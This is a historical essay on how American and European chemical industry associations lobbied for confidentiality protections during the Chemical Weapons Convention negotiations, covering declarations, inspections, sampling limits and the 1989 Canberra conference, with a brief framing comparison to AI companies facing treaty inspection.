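# How the chemical industry lobbied for confidentiality in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what AI developers may ask for in treaty talks

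## Why a chemical weapons ban reached into commercial factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they have. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva over about two decades, 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body in The Hague that collects reports from member states and sends out inspectors.

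Earlier arms control treaties mostly limited weapons that governments owned and had little effect on private companies. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, opened two contractor-run American plants to Soviet inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention required thousands of civilian factories to report their activities and made them subject to international inspection. The large manufacturers supported the ban but worried about what inspectors would see. A treaty that sent inspectors into AI companies would create a similar conflict, since those companies also depend partly on secrecy.

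### Dual-use chemicals

Thiodiglycol, a sulphur-containing solvent in ballpoint pen ink, is one chemical step away from mustard agent, the blistering weapon used in the First World War and again by Iraq against Iran in the 1980s. Such substances are called dual-use. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Congress's research agency, nearly all the chemicals that go into chemical weapons also have legitimate uses, in products such as pesticides, pharmaceuticals, plastics and paints. Industry was producing millions of tons a year of phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both of them weapons in the First World War.

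The equipment is also dual-use. A nuclear weapon needs a large, specialised and expensive industrial base, but a nerve agent can be made with commercial equipment that any country can buy. Corrosion-resistant reactors and unusual containment might alert an inspector, but a government willing to risk its workers' safety could do without them. It could also make a closely related pesticide in the same plant, which could leave an inspector's chemical tests inconclusive.

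In *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute, Thomas Bernauer (1990) recorded the Western argument that satellites could not detect a violation, because a weapons plant looks much like a peaceful chemical plant from outside. Western states also argued, with support from the non-aligned states, that only the two superpowers had adequate satellite surveillance, and that they might not share what they found for fear of exposing their sources.

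Verification therefore meant inspecting plants in person. The United States alone had about 20,000 of them, with roughly a third of the world's chemical production capacity, and the industry employed some 846,000 Americans in 1991. Even with inspectors, US intelligence agencies had poor confidence in their ability to monitor the most demanding parts of the treaty, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). The agencies blamed the number of sites, the dual-use nature of most plants and products, and the ease of hiding or disguising most forbidden work.

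### The talks in Geneva

Governments negotiated the convention in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of forty states that met in Geneva for about six months a year and decided by consensus. Its committee on chemical weapons kept a joint draft, the "rolling text", which it updated each session. Ian Kenyon, in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, describes how the draft recorded both agreement and disagreement. Wording that everyone had accepted appeared as clean text, rival wordings stood in square brackets, and footnotes and appendices recorded concerns that nobody had yet turned into treaty language. One delegation's objection could be enough to put a provision in brackets, so an industry that had influence with even one important government could affect the draft.

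The structure of the rolling text came largely from a draft that George Bush, then US vice-president, brought to Geneva in April 1984. A month earlier, the UN Secretary-General had issued a report confirming the use of mustard gas and nerve agent in the Iran-Iraq War. In *Implementing A Global Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson identified the draft's most novel feature as short-notice challenge inspections, which one state could demand of another with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union and some American allies thought these inspections too intrusive.

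Private companies were at first largely outside this scheme. The American drafters confined mandatory inspections mainly to government sites, with the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches in mind. A state could refuse inspections elsewhere. Bernauer writes that the Soviet Union wanted all private installations covered, including the plants of American multinationals in any country. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspection. Kenyon writes that negotiators were also coming to see that a scheme limited to government property would not give enough confidence, because privately owned plants could matter so much in making the weapons.

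The 1991 Gulf War added to the pressure for a treaty. Coalition troops faced an Iraqi army that had chemical weapons and had recently used them. In May 1991, after the fighting, the United States gave up its plan to keep a reserve of chemical weapons until every state capable of making them had joined the treaty. The Conference sent a finished text to the United Nations on 3 September 1992, and the treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993.

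### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The ban covers any toxic chemical, including those not yet invented, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Inspectors need something narrower to work from. The three lists, or schedules, in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* "identify chemicals for the application of verification measures", but a substance can be a chemical weapon without appearing on any of them.

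The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules by both their danger and their commercial use. Schedule 1 holds the classic warfare agents and their last-stage ingredients, which have little or no commercial use. Under the criteria in OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019), industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes, but it may make Schedule 3 chemicals in such quantities. Phosgene has killed many soldiers, but it is in Schedule 3 because industry uses so much of it, and it carries lighter duties than thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical.

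The negotiators also argued at length about plants that handle no listed chemicals but could easily switch to them. They considered adding a fourth schedule or naming particular processes, such as fluorination, but chose a more open class of "discrete organic chemicals", which covers most carbon compounds that a plant makes by synthesis. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, which excludes oil refineries. The reporting threshold is lower for compounds with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the usual building blocks of warfare agents. The Office of Technology Assessment set out the main thresholds as follows.

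| Class | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that opens a plant to routine inspection | Notice of a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agents, ricin | 100 grams | 10 kilograms | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, the hallucinogen BZ | 1 kilogram to 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons | 48 hours |
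| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 metric tons | 200 metric tons | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemical plants | Most synthetic carbon compounds | 200 metric tons, or 30 with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 metric tons | 120 hours |

Most of the factories fell into the open class, in the last row. Early estimates put at least 10,000 American plants there, compared with about 1,000 above the reporting threshold for Schedule 3 and 200 to 300 above the one for Schedule 2.

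Each member state first reports to the OPCW on its relevant plants, using figures it collects from the companies. It files this declaration once when the treaty takes effect and then every year. The figures for Schedule 2 chemicals would be useful to a competitor, because they cover production, processing, consumption, imports and exports in the past year and what the company expects to do in the next.

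A routine inspection checks whether a plant matches its declaration and does not imply an accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment expected teams of about six to ten people to examine the equipment, take samples and audit the records. They would check that the plant was making no warfare agents, that its quantities of dual-use chemicals matched its declared needs, and that nothing was being sent to a secret site. At a Schedule 2 plant, a facility agreement normally specifies in advance which areas the team may enter, where it may take samples and which records it may read.

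A challenge inspection, by contrast, begins when one member state suspects another of a violation and requests an inspection, which can be at any site, declared or undeclared. The inspected state must accept the team, though it can use managed access, a set of rules for shielding anything unrelated to chemical weapons. American manufacturers expected these visits to be rare, because a request amounts to an accusation of cheating.

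The treaty drafts of the late 1980s had a gap. A plant could be able to make chemical weapons but handle no listed chemical, so routine inspectors would not visit it. A challenge inspection would be a grave step to take against a factory just for having the right equipment. In 1989 West Germany and Britain proposed additional procedures for these plants, and diplomats came to call such visits ad hoc inspections. The finished treaty has no inspection by that name, but it covers many of the same factories through its open class of organic chemical plants.

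### What a factory visit can give away

A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, process, device or formula that its owner keeps from competitors. Chemical companies depend heavily on trade secrets. The basic synthesis of most bulk chemicals is published, so one producer often beats another through know-how, such as a catalyst that raises the yield, the order and timing of what goes into the reactor, or a slight change of temperature at one step. Industry specialists quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment thought such small differences could "make or break" a company's balance sheet.

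Patents often protect a chemical plant's know-how poorly. At the time, a US patent gave the inventor a 17-year monopoly in return for a detailed public description. Much plant know-how does not qualify, because it improves a known process without being a real invention. When it does qualify, publication may help a rival develop something similar. American companies also complained that many foreign countries had weak patent laws or did not enforce them, and many companies regarded a published patent as "a license to steal".

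Secrecy has weaknesses too. The law offers no remedy against a competitor who discovers the same technique independently, and it protects a secret only if the owner takes concrete steps to guard it. A company that relies on secrecy therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to care about who enters its plant.

A skilled chemical engineer can learn a fair amount from looking around a chemical plant, even though a layman would see only a tangle of pipes. The Office of Technology Assessment collected the industry's own list of where a plant could reveal confidential information. Gauges on an instrument panel may show the exact temperature and pressure of a process. Labels and shipping papers can reveal the purity of the raw materials and the names of the suppliers. Pipework is harder to interpret, but someone who has seen the layout and also has the engineering diagrams could work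 out flow rates and other process conditions. Plant records range from customer lists to full process documents. Residue from a valve or a seal may even reveal other products that the company makes on the same equipment, including ones irrelevant to the treaty.

But inspectors need much of this material to do their work. They cannot tell from the equipment whether a plant has made a nerve agent, so they must take samples, and a sample from the middle of the production line may contain a proprietary catalyst. For that case, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested giving inspectors the raw material and the final product but withholding the mixture in between, though not every conflict is so easily resolved. What the inspectors learn may also go back to The Hague, where the treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW stores and releases it. A company might not discover a leak for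 years, because the first sign is often a foreign competitor selling a similar product at a price that doesn't have to cover research costs.

Manufacturers took these worries to the negotiators through their trade associations. The leading one in the United States was the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose 180 member companies owned more than 90 percent of the country's chemical production capacity. CEFIC, a federation of national associations, represented the European industry. The Chemical Industries Association represented British producers, and the Japan Chemical Industry Association represented Japanese producers. Together with Canadian and Australian counterparts, these bodies took part in an industry forum that grew out of a conference in Canberra in September 1989 and met regularly in Geneva to advise the diplomats. Small specialist firms, some of which depended on their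 expertise in a single reaction, probably had the most to lose from a leak. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most of them had lacked the time or money to follow the talks.

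## The American manufacturers' position: support the ban and limit what must be revealed

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War, and companies later successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the previous treaty on chemical weapons. The protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their manufacture, and the United States ratified it only in 1975. In 1978, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), then called the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, began to support talks on a much stricter ban.

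The CMA wanted inspections that would deter illicit production without overburdening ordinary business. Most of its specific requests concerned that burden, especially what companies would have to reveal.

### The policy and the people behind it

For the first nine years, the CMA's support probably required little of its members. The talks were slow, and foreign inspections of private plants became a realistic prospect only in August 1987, when the Soviet Union made a concession on challenge inspection. That October, the CMA's board adopted a formal policy committing the industry to work for the treaty, and the association was already urging changes to the draft.

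The CMA also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten major companies, who met regularly with US officials to discuss unresolved issues in the negotiations. Its chairman was Will Carpenter of Monsanto, a plant physiologist by training. A biography published by the Washington think tank CSIS (2004) describes him as a principal representative of the American industry in the negotiations. Kyle Olson, who worked on the treaty for the CMA, presented the industry's case to specialists. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, a quarterly on the talks, published Olson's "industry perspective" in autumn 1988 and Carpenter's "industry view" in March 1992, according to an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

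When the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (1988) met in California that September, Carpenter had fifteen minutes on the agenda and reported that the group had reached agreement in four areas with its counterparts in Canada, Japan and Europe. It was also preparing a trial inspection of several American plants. The group had briefed the staffs of both presidential candidates, George Bush and Michael Dukakis, so that it would have contacts in the next administration whoever won. Carpenter thought a treaty was possible within four years, and the Conference on Disarmament sent off the finished text nine days before those four years were up.

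By 1992 the CMA had long been helping with the negotiations. Carpenter testified for it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 1 May, and the CMA followed up on 18 May with a letter to the committee's chairman, Claiborne Pell. The appendix to the committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992) reprints the letter, in which the CMA described itself and its members as "strong supporters" of the convention and of "efficient, effective verification methods". Over the previous five years, company representatives had often travelled to Geneva to consult the American and other delegations. They had given the US negotiators technical advice on inspection methods, and member companies had hosted trial inspections. The CMA also thanked Pell for supporting the industry's position on verification.

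Carpenter was blunter in a trade magazine at the end of that year, saying that good communication had allowed the industry to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed. This was partly true, since few diplomats had run a chemical plant. But the same executives were also advising on what was convenient for the industry, and it is hard to separate that from technical advice.

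The Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, a main source for the American demands, had industry people among its advisers and reviewers. Carpenter sat on the advisory panel, and the reviewers included Olson, CMA lawyer Michael Walls, and employees of Du Pont and Dow. The study is therefore a good guide to what the manufacturers wanted, but it found less reason for concern than they did. It concluded that inspections would probably add only marginally to the industrial espionage that companies already faced.

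### Declarations: few figures, in broad ranges

American manufacturers already gave their own government much sensitive information. The federal pesticide law, for example, lets a company mark parts of a filing as confidential and makes it a crime for a federal employee to knowingly disclose them. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that regulators generally protected such material well, citing a 1990 chapter by Olson. The CMA still wanted the treaty's declarations to contain as little data as possible, and the least sensitive data that would suffice. For example, it wanted companies to report their production of scheduled chemicals in broad ranges instead of exact figures.

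To support its concern, the association had commissioned SRI International, a contract research institute in California, to study how federal and state reporting rules affected companies' sensitive information. In its July 1992 report, SRI concluded that a trained engineer could combine pieces of data that did not individually deserve trade-secret protection with other available information and "reverse-engineer" a company's technology. SRI also found that many chemical companies were already obtaining their competitors' compliance reports under false pretences, by hiring consultants or law firms to request the documents so that the companies' names never appeared.

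An invented example shows how such a reconstruction might work. Suppose a plant turns thiodiglycol into an ingredient for dyes, and the chemistry allows at most 1.2 tons of product from each ton of thiodiglycol. The plant declares under the treaty that it consumed 500 tons, and it reports 450 tons of product in a separate filing with a state pollution agency. A competitor can combine these seemingly harmless numbers to work out the plant's yield. The 500 tons could have made at most 600 tons of product, so the yield was 75 percent. If the competitor gets only 65 percent, it also learns that a better process exists and roughly how much it is worth. Further filings on waste, emissions or energy might suggest where the improvement lies.

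Now suppose the plant declares its consumption only as "400 to 600 tons". The yield could be anything from about 63 to 94 percent, which makes the declaration far less useful to a rival but also less useful to an inspector. The plant could take in 90 extra tons of thiodiglycol, convert them to mustard agent, and still file a truthful declaration, because 590 tons falls within the range. Treaty inspectors would want to compare the raw materials going into a plant with the products coming out, essentially the calculation a competitor would use to find the yield. Inspectors could still ask for the exact figures at the plant, but they would then depend more on access to records, which the manufacturers also wanted to limit.

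The SRI study is weaker as an argument against this treaty. The CMA paid for it, and it examined how information leaked through reports that American law already required. If engineers could reconstruct processes from those filings, the treaty would add one more source to the large amount of information they already had. It would be a new kind of source, though, because the figures would leave the country and some of the people handling them in The Hague would come from nations with competing industries.

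The manufacturers also worried about what the US government would release. The Freedom of Information Act lets individuals and companies request government documents, and foreigners have the same rights as Americans. Some analysts alleged that foreign corporations systematically used the act, through US law firms and consultants, to collect American companies' secrets. Agencies could already withhold business information if releasing it would probably damage the competitive position of the company that had supplied it. Many agencies also warned the company before releasing anything, and the company could then sue to stop the release.

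The industry traced the gap to a ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the court had ruled that if certain corporate information did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, agencies could not withhold it just because the company had labelled it confidential. Walls argued in 1992 that this was too narrow. The industry wanted an exemption for everything that companies considered confidential. The SRI finding that harmless-looking data can reveal a secret when combined gives this some support. But the exemption would also have let the companies that wanted secrecy decide what was secret, with no court to check their decisions.

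The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using a 1988 law against diverting chemicals to illegal drug makers as a model. The law required manufacturers to report certain sales, and it required the attorney general to limit the release of proprietary information "to the maximum extent feasible". A company harmed by an unauthorised disclosure could sue the person responsible, unless that person worked for the Drug Enforcement Administration.

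### Inspections: limits agreed before the team arrives

Domestic inspectors had been visiting American chemical plants for years, but foreign ones almost never had. The Office of Technology Assessment found one exception, a handful of companies that made sterile drugs for sale in Britain. The British Medicines Control Agency inspected their plants periodically, with one to two months' notice, and needed a company's permission to release any information. Treaty inspectors would come at much shorter notice, in multinational teams that could include nationals of rival industrial countries, and would answer to an organisation not subject to American law.

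The manufacturers therefore wanted to settle as much as possible in advance, through facility agreements. Without one, a plant manager might have to argue over each door and filing cabinet while the inspectors waited, knowing that a refusal could look like evidence of cheating. Negotiating an agreement would also make a company decide which secrets it needed to protect. But a government planning to cheat would learn from the same agreement where inspectors were unlikely to look.

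Records probably mattered most to the CMA. Walls told the Office of Technology Assessment that access to production records arguably created the greatest risk of losing proprietary data, and that companies would have to draw a line at what was essential for checking compliance. They wanted to keep several kinds of file closed:

- temperatures, pressures, catalysts and reaction times
- production yields
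- the mix of products that a plant makes
- lists of suppliers and customers

The manufacturers wanted inspectors to use audits to answer specific questions, not for "fishing expeditions". That limit is reasonable for customer lists, which reveal little about whether a plant is making nerve agent. It is harder to defend for yields, because an inspector who compares inputs with outputs is calculating a yield whether or not the company discloses it.

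One possible compromise was for companies to keep separate accounts for scheduled chemicals and show inspectors only those. The accounts would be expensive to set up but would make later reports easier to produce. Inspectors might still insist on seeing all of a plant's production records to check that the separate accounts were accurate.

The industry asked that inspectors analyse samples at the plant and test only for the presence or absence of chemicals the treaty controlled. On-site analysis would keep samples from leaving the plant, after which their owner could no longer know what tests anyone ran on them. The limit on testing was needed because a laboratory instrument that can identify sarin can usually identify many other compounds too, including a solvent or by-product that gives clues to how a process works.

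The second restriction weakened verification, because the treaty also bans chemical weapons that are not on its lists, and a test that reports only listed chemicals would miss a new agent. Soviet chemists, for example, were developing the novichok nerve agents during the negotiations, and those agents were not on the lists when the treaty opened for signature.

The manufacturers also cared about who the inspectors were. Inspectors need to know chemical engineering, and many people who do have worked for chemical companies. An inspector who planned to return to a former employer would have a reason to remember details of other companies' plants. The industry wanted governments to be able to reject inspectors they did not trust. Some analysts wanted inspectors to wait five years before returning to industry, and others opposed recruiting from industry at all. Permanent posts at the OPCW might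 have reduced the temptation with fewer drawbacks, but the organisation's budget was likely to limit how many it could offer.

### After a leak: secrecy duties and compensation

Industry officials expected that even honest inspectors would talk informally among themselves about the plants they had seen and unintentionally reveal secrets. Manufacturers' associations therefore pressed for binding secrecy rules within the OPCW.

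The CMA told the Office of Technology Assessment that there was "a reasonable likelihood" that the OPCW could protect the information it held. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, was a precedent, since no government or plant operator had ever complained that it had compromised their trade secrets. The CMA's position was more moderate than its rhetoric about espionage might suggest, and it means that the association objected most strongly to inspectors collecting the data at all.

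American companies were generally willing to pay the ordinary costs of complying with the treaty, but some thought they should be able to recover their losses if an official stole or leaked a secret. The treaty provided no way to do this, and there were obstacles to suing each of the obvious defendants.

| Whom the company might sue | Why it would probably get nothing |
|---|---|
| The OPCW | The treaty gives the organisation immunity from lawsuits |
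| The inspector | The Director-General would first have to lift the inspector's immunity, and an individual could rarely pay for the loss |
| The foreign company that used the secret | The victim would have to prove a connection between that company and someone on the inspection team |
| The US government | It would have to accept liability voluntarily |

The main difficulty was proving theft. A rival's suspiciously similar product would not prove that a theft had occurred, let alone which member of a multinational inspection team was responsible. So the industry asked the US government for a simple administrative process to arbitrate claims and pay the valid ones. In effect, manufacturers were asking taxpayers to insure them against a loss they could rarely prove in court. The request had some logic, because the government would be letting the inspectors in. But a process easy enough for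 victims of theft to use would also attract companies that had lost to a better competitor.

### Why the manufacturers helped at all

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons why the CMA chose to help with the treaty rather than oppose it or stay silent: the industry no longer made chemical weapons, the CMA wanted to influence the text before others settled it, and it expected that support would help its reputation and opposition would badly damage it.

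The first of these explains why the industry had little to lose from a ban, but not why executives spent five years travelling to Geneva. The first was also partly a choice. The US Army spent the 1980s trying to build a new generation of binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals combine into nerve agent on the way to the target. The programme needed commercial suppliers, and in 1982 the Army was looking for a company to make QL, one of the two components of a nerve-agent bomb.

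In the spring of 1990 several companies, including Occidental Chemical, refused to sell the Army thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical it wanted for making an ingredient of its binary artillery shell. The government tried to force the sale and then backed down, and it made no attempt to buy the chemical abroad. In May the United States offered to halt binary production, and at the start of June it signed an agreement on chemical arms with the Soviet Union. Those diplomatic moves had other causes, so the refusals were probably only part of the reason the programme ended. But they show that some companies were turning down weapons business.

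Reputation is the most natural explanation for that. In 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations on American campuses against recruiters from Dow, which made napalm. Seven companies, including Dow and Monsanto, were later sued over Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Monsanto's share of the 1984 settlement was 46 percent, or about $83 million. In the 1970s residents of Love Canal, in New York State, discovered that their neighbourhood stood on a chemical dump. Occidental Chemical's parent company owned the firm that had buried the waste there, which gave Occidental Chemical a particular reason to avoid being linked to nerve gas. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

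On this view, an industry will accept costly regulation if doing so repairs its image and protects its long-run profits. Internal records of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) offer some support. At the September 1988 meeting where Carpenter reported on the treaty, the CMA's board spent much longer on the public reaction to a new federal law that made companies disclose their toxic releases than on the treaty. The next day it voted unanimously for Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety commitments, and gave it $250,000 and three staff for the rest of the financial year. The board's Public Perception Committee had proposed the programme. The CMA's *Responsible Care* statement gave the motive, which was that public concerns, "whether real or perceived", had a direct impact on the industry.

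Critics described the programme in much the same way. LaPlante (1998) called it a campaign to reverse the industry's bad image in *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG. The report cited the CMA's own surveys, which had found little public confidence in the industry.

Still, the board dealt with Responsible Care and the treaty as separate agenda items, under different committees. The programme covered pollution, health and safety, and nothing in the minutes links it to chemical weapons. The industry's work on the treaty was also quiet for something meant mainly as public relations, consisting largely of technical advice and meetings with officials. It doesn't seem to have changed many minds in Congress either. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes the CMA's president as saying, during the ratification fight, that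 every senator he visited "acts surprised" to find the industry behind the treaty.

The timing fits a wish to shape the text better than a wish for good publicity. Agent Orange, Love Canal and Bhopal had all damaged the industry by the end of 1984, but the board did not adopt its policy until October 1987, after the Soviet concession had made inspections of private plants much more likely. The company trips to Geneva date from about the same time. The CMA's requests also support this explanation, because a company that wanted only good publicity could have endorsed the treaty and left the sampling rules to others.

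Monsanto had good reasons to want both a treaty and a say in its rules. It had paid the largest share of the Agent Orange settlement, and its main herbicide, glyphosate, is a phosphorus compound, which put its plants close to the chemistry that inspectors would care about most.

The treaty could also help American manufacturers sell abroad. American export controls on chemicals were strict, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that aligning them with the treaty could make it easier to sell to other member states. It considered this a strong incentive for the industry to support ratification, although the change would probably take years. A treaty with wide membership would also put foreign producers under the same reporting rules. American manufacturers pursued this aim with their overseas counterparts at the 1989 Canberra conference and in a joint paper in 1991.

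Concern for its reputation probably led the industry to support the ban publicly, while commercial interest determined what it asked for. The CMA's support was therefore dependable but conditional. One analyst of the ratification debate wrote that the industry thought it could accept the treaty only if the inspection procedures were "carefully developed and scrupulously honored". The Office of Technology Assessment did not expect chemical producers to oppose ratification openly, because the public supported the ban so strongly. It expected them to press their demands through the American implementing law and the committees in The Hague that were still writing the detailed inspection procedures.

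## The European and international associations' position: narrow the intrusive visits and share the burden

CEFIC, the European federation, declared its support for the treaty on 7 December 1987, eight weeks after the CMA did so in the United States. Bernauer found that CEFIC, the CMA and the Japanese association held similar views. They backed the ban, wanted protection for confidential business information, and offered advice on inspection rules, reporting methods and the secretariat of the future OPCW.

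The European associations differed from the CMA partly in experience. Almost no American chemical company had admitted a foreign inspector, but West German companies had undergone international arms inspections since the 1950s. CEFIC also paid particular attention to ad hoc inspections, the proposed visits to plants not on the regular inspection list.

### West Germany's earlier inspections

In 1954 West Germany promised its neighbours that it would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. This was one of the conditions for regaining its sovereignty and joining the Western European Union (WEU), a defence pact between Britain and six continental states. The WEU set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments in Paris to check that West Germany kept its promise.

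The original plan called for snap checks at factories and depots, according to a newspaper report from Paris that October, kept in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Inspectors would have free access on demand and could see all the relevant accounts and documents. Three decades later, the American manufacturers most feared inspections much like these.

In practice the agency was much weaker. It had only about 20 experts, according to CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of European history, and they had to cover conventional arms as well. Surprise visits to private factories also needed a firmer legal basis, and the WEU states tried to supply one in a convention that West Germany signed in December 1957. In a parliamentary question recorded in Hansard's *Armaments Supervision*, a British member described the convention as indemnifying private firms for any damage from test checks. The CMA later asked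 the US government for something similar.

West Germany still had not ratified this convention in June 1961, when the minister Edward Heath told the House of Commons that it was "designed to provide a proper legal basis for surprise inspections" (Hansard 1961). Until the convention took effect, a German company probably had no clear duty to admit an unannounced inspector and no assurance of compensation if the visit harmed it.

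Inspections still went ahead. Hansard (1963) reports 22 in West Germany during 1962, six of them at missile depots or missile units, so at most 16 were at other kinds of site. In a 1971 note, *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale*, the agency described itself as the only experimental laboratory for arms control techniques. Meselson wrote in January 1989 that its inspectors knew the Western European chemical industry well and were still visiting chemical plants.

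It is hard to tell whether this history made German companies readier to accept treaty inspectors. A chapter on German policy published by FES, a German political foundation, argues that an "education in multilateralism" through NATO and the WEU shaped the country's approach to arms control. But that describes the government, which was one of the two that proposed ad hoc inspections in 1989. Some German companies did voluntarily let visitors in. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2012) mentions that Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, visited West German chemical plants in the late 1970s. Pugwash also visited American and Swedish plants in those years, so this openness was not unique to Germany.

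German companies also had a more recent reason to cooperate. German participants had helped to build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya, and the US government, frustrated that Bonn had not acted, made their involvement public. It is probably the best documented case of chemical weapons proliferation, according to The Trench (2018), a website about chemical and biological weapons. After Rabta, an industry that resisted inspection would have looked as if it had something to hide. The scandal probably did more than the WEU's few visits to make German manufacturers cooperative, but CEFIC still tried to restrict the inspections that the West German government was proposing.

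British manufacturers had no comparable history, because the WEU agency inspected factories on the Continent.

### CEFIC's limit on ad hoc inspections

West Germany and Britain wanted ad hoc inspections to cover chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 as well as Schedule 1. A CEFIC paper argued that inspectors on these visits should check only that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals. CEFIC proposed this partly to prevent the loss of confidential information, according to Greco's *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991), a study for an Italian foreign policy institute.

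The limit would have protected secrets because inspectors need less company information to check for Schedule 1 chemicals than for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Hardly any company has a legitimate reason to make a Schedule 1 chemical, so inspectors can test for sarin or mustard agent, and a negative result can end the visit. Companies make Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals legally, so finding one proves very little. Inspectors then have to ask how much the plant makes, whether the government should have declared it, and where the product goes, which leads them to production records and customer lists.

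Most Western governments thought that ad hoc inspections would be ineffective unless they covered Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. For example, a government could make thiodiglycol, which is one step from mustard agent, at an undeclared factory and send it to a secret workshop for that last step. Inspectors who could look only for Schedule 1 chemicals would find no mustard agent at the factory. The Western governments had the stronger argument, since anyone planning to cheat would want to keep the last step away from a commercial plant.

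The companies also cared about how inspectors would choose a plant. West Germany proposed random selection and Britain proposed quotas. Greco thought random selection suited the industry better, because companies wanted these visits to be as neutral as possible. A plant chosen at random has not been accused of anything. Governments had also reported from their trial inspections that disputes over confidential information were much easier to settle when the inspectors and the plant's staff were cooperating.

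Like the CMA, CEFIC strongly favored facility agreements for regular inspections, which would also have recorded how confidential each kind of information was. Greco objected mainly to the cost, since officials would have to negotiate a separate agreement for every plant. Sweden proposed dropping the agreements altogether, arguing that this would benefit companies because the OPCW would no longer need to store detailed information about each facility. An agreement would help protect a company's secrets, but the company would have to let the OPCW keep a description of its plant in The Hague. Without one, it would depend on the treaty's general protections, which were still incomplete in 1991.

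### The Canberra conference

Governments and manufacturers met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. The conference, which US Secretary of State James Baker had announced in March, was originally meant to address the growing trade in ingredients and technology for chemical weapons. The United States and Australia belonged to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls on such goods. Many non-aligned countries thought these controls discriminated against them and would hold back their industries.

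The response was so cool that a boycott seemed possible, so the organisers changed the theme. The Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, told the Conference on Disarmament in June that the meeting would support the treaty talks. The Group of 21, the non-aligned countries' caucus in Geneva, was still suspicious, and in August it warned against using the Canberra meeting to promote export controls or to start a rival negotiation.

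Bernauer counted 66 states at the conference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, the industry delegates represented 95 percent of the world's chemical producers. Producers from Iran and Iraq joined the industry's statement, although each country was accused of using chemical weapons against the other. Libya and Syria did not attend.

The manufacturers' seven-point statement expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and called for a treaty that would include the destruction of all existing stocks and weapons plants. Tom Reynolds, the chief Australian industry delegate, said it was the first time the global industry had "ever made a statement on anything". The American, European, Japanese and Australian industries had spent months negotiating the statement in private.

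Developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared that a ban would slow their economic development. The manufacturers therefore asked for a treaty that "protects the free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals and transfer of technology". This addressed the developing countries' main complaint about export controls and suited Western companies that wanted to sell to them.

The manufacturers promised to work with governments on the treaty and to go on helping until it took effect. Associations from seven countries, including West Germany, Britain and the United States, also announced that they had started or would soon start policing themselves. Under the CMA's programme, as Bernauer describes it, 175 companies would review their export procedures, keep records of sensitive exports and voluntarily report suspicious orders to the US government. This could help to detect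 another case like Rabta, but it involved no foreign inspectors, and each company would decide what to report.

The statement endorsed an "effectively verifiable" ban but left open the hardest question, which was what plants inspectors could enter and what they could read there. That probably made the statement easier to sign, because the big producers had been divided over inspections before Canberra. Its value was mainly political. Trapp, a former OPCW official, considers the backing of industry and civil society critical to ratification in many countries, and negotiators who expected to need that backing had good reason to listen to the manufacturers' views on the details.

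### The industry forum in Geneva

The manufacturers also announced at Canberra that they would set up an international industry forum in Geneva. Industry experts had been meeting informally in Switzerland since 1987. In the last week of June 1989, for example, the American, Canadian, Australian, European and Japanese associations met with each other and with the delegations. The forum was to replace these informal meetings, bring in producers from outside the industrialised countries, and keep giving advice once the treaty was in force.

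The negotiation ran on consensus, so if the CMA persuaded only the Americans, another delegation could still block a provision the CMA wanted. In a common forum, the associations could agree on a position and then present it to many delegations at once. Governments would also find a shared position harder to dismiss as one country's commercial interest. In its May 1992 letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the CMA took credit for "forging an international industry position" through its work with foreign associations.

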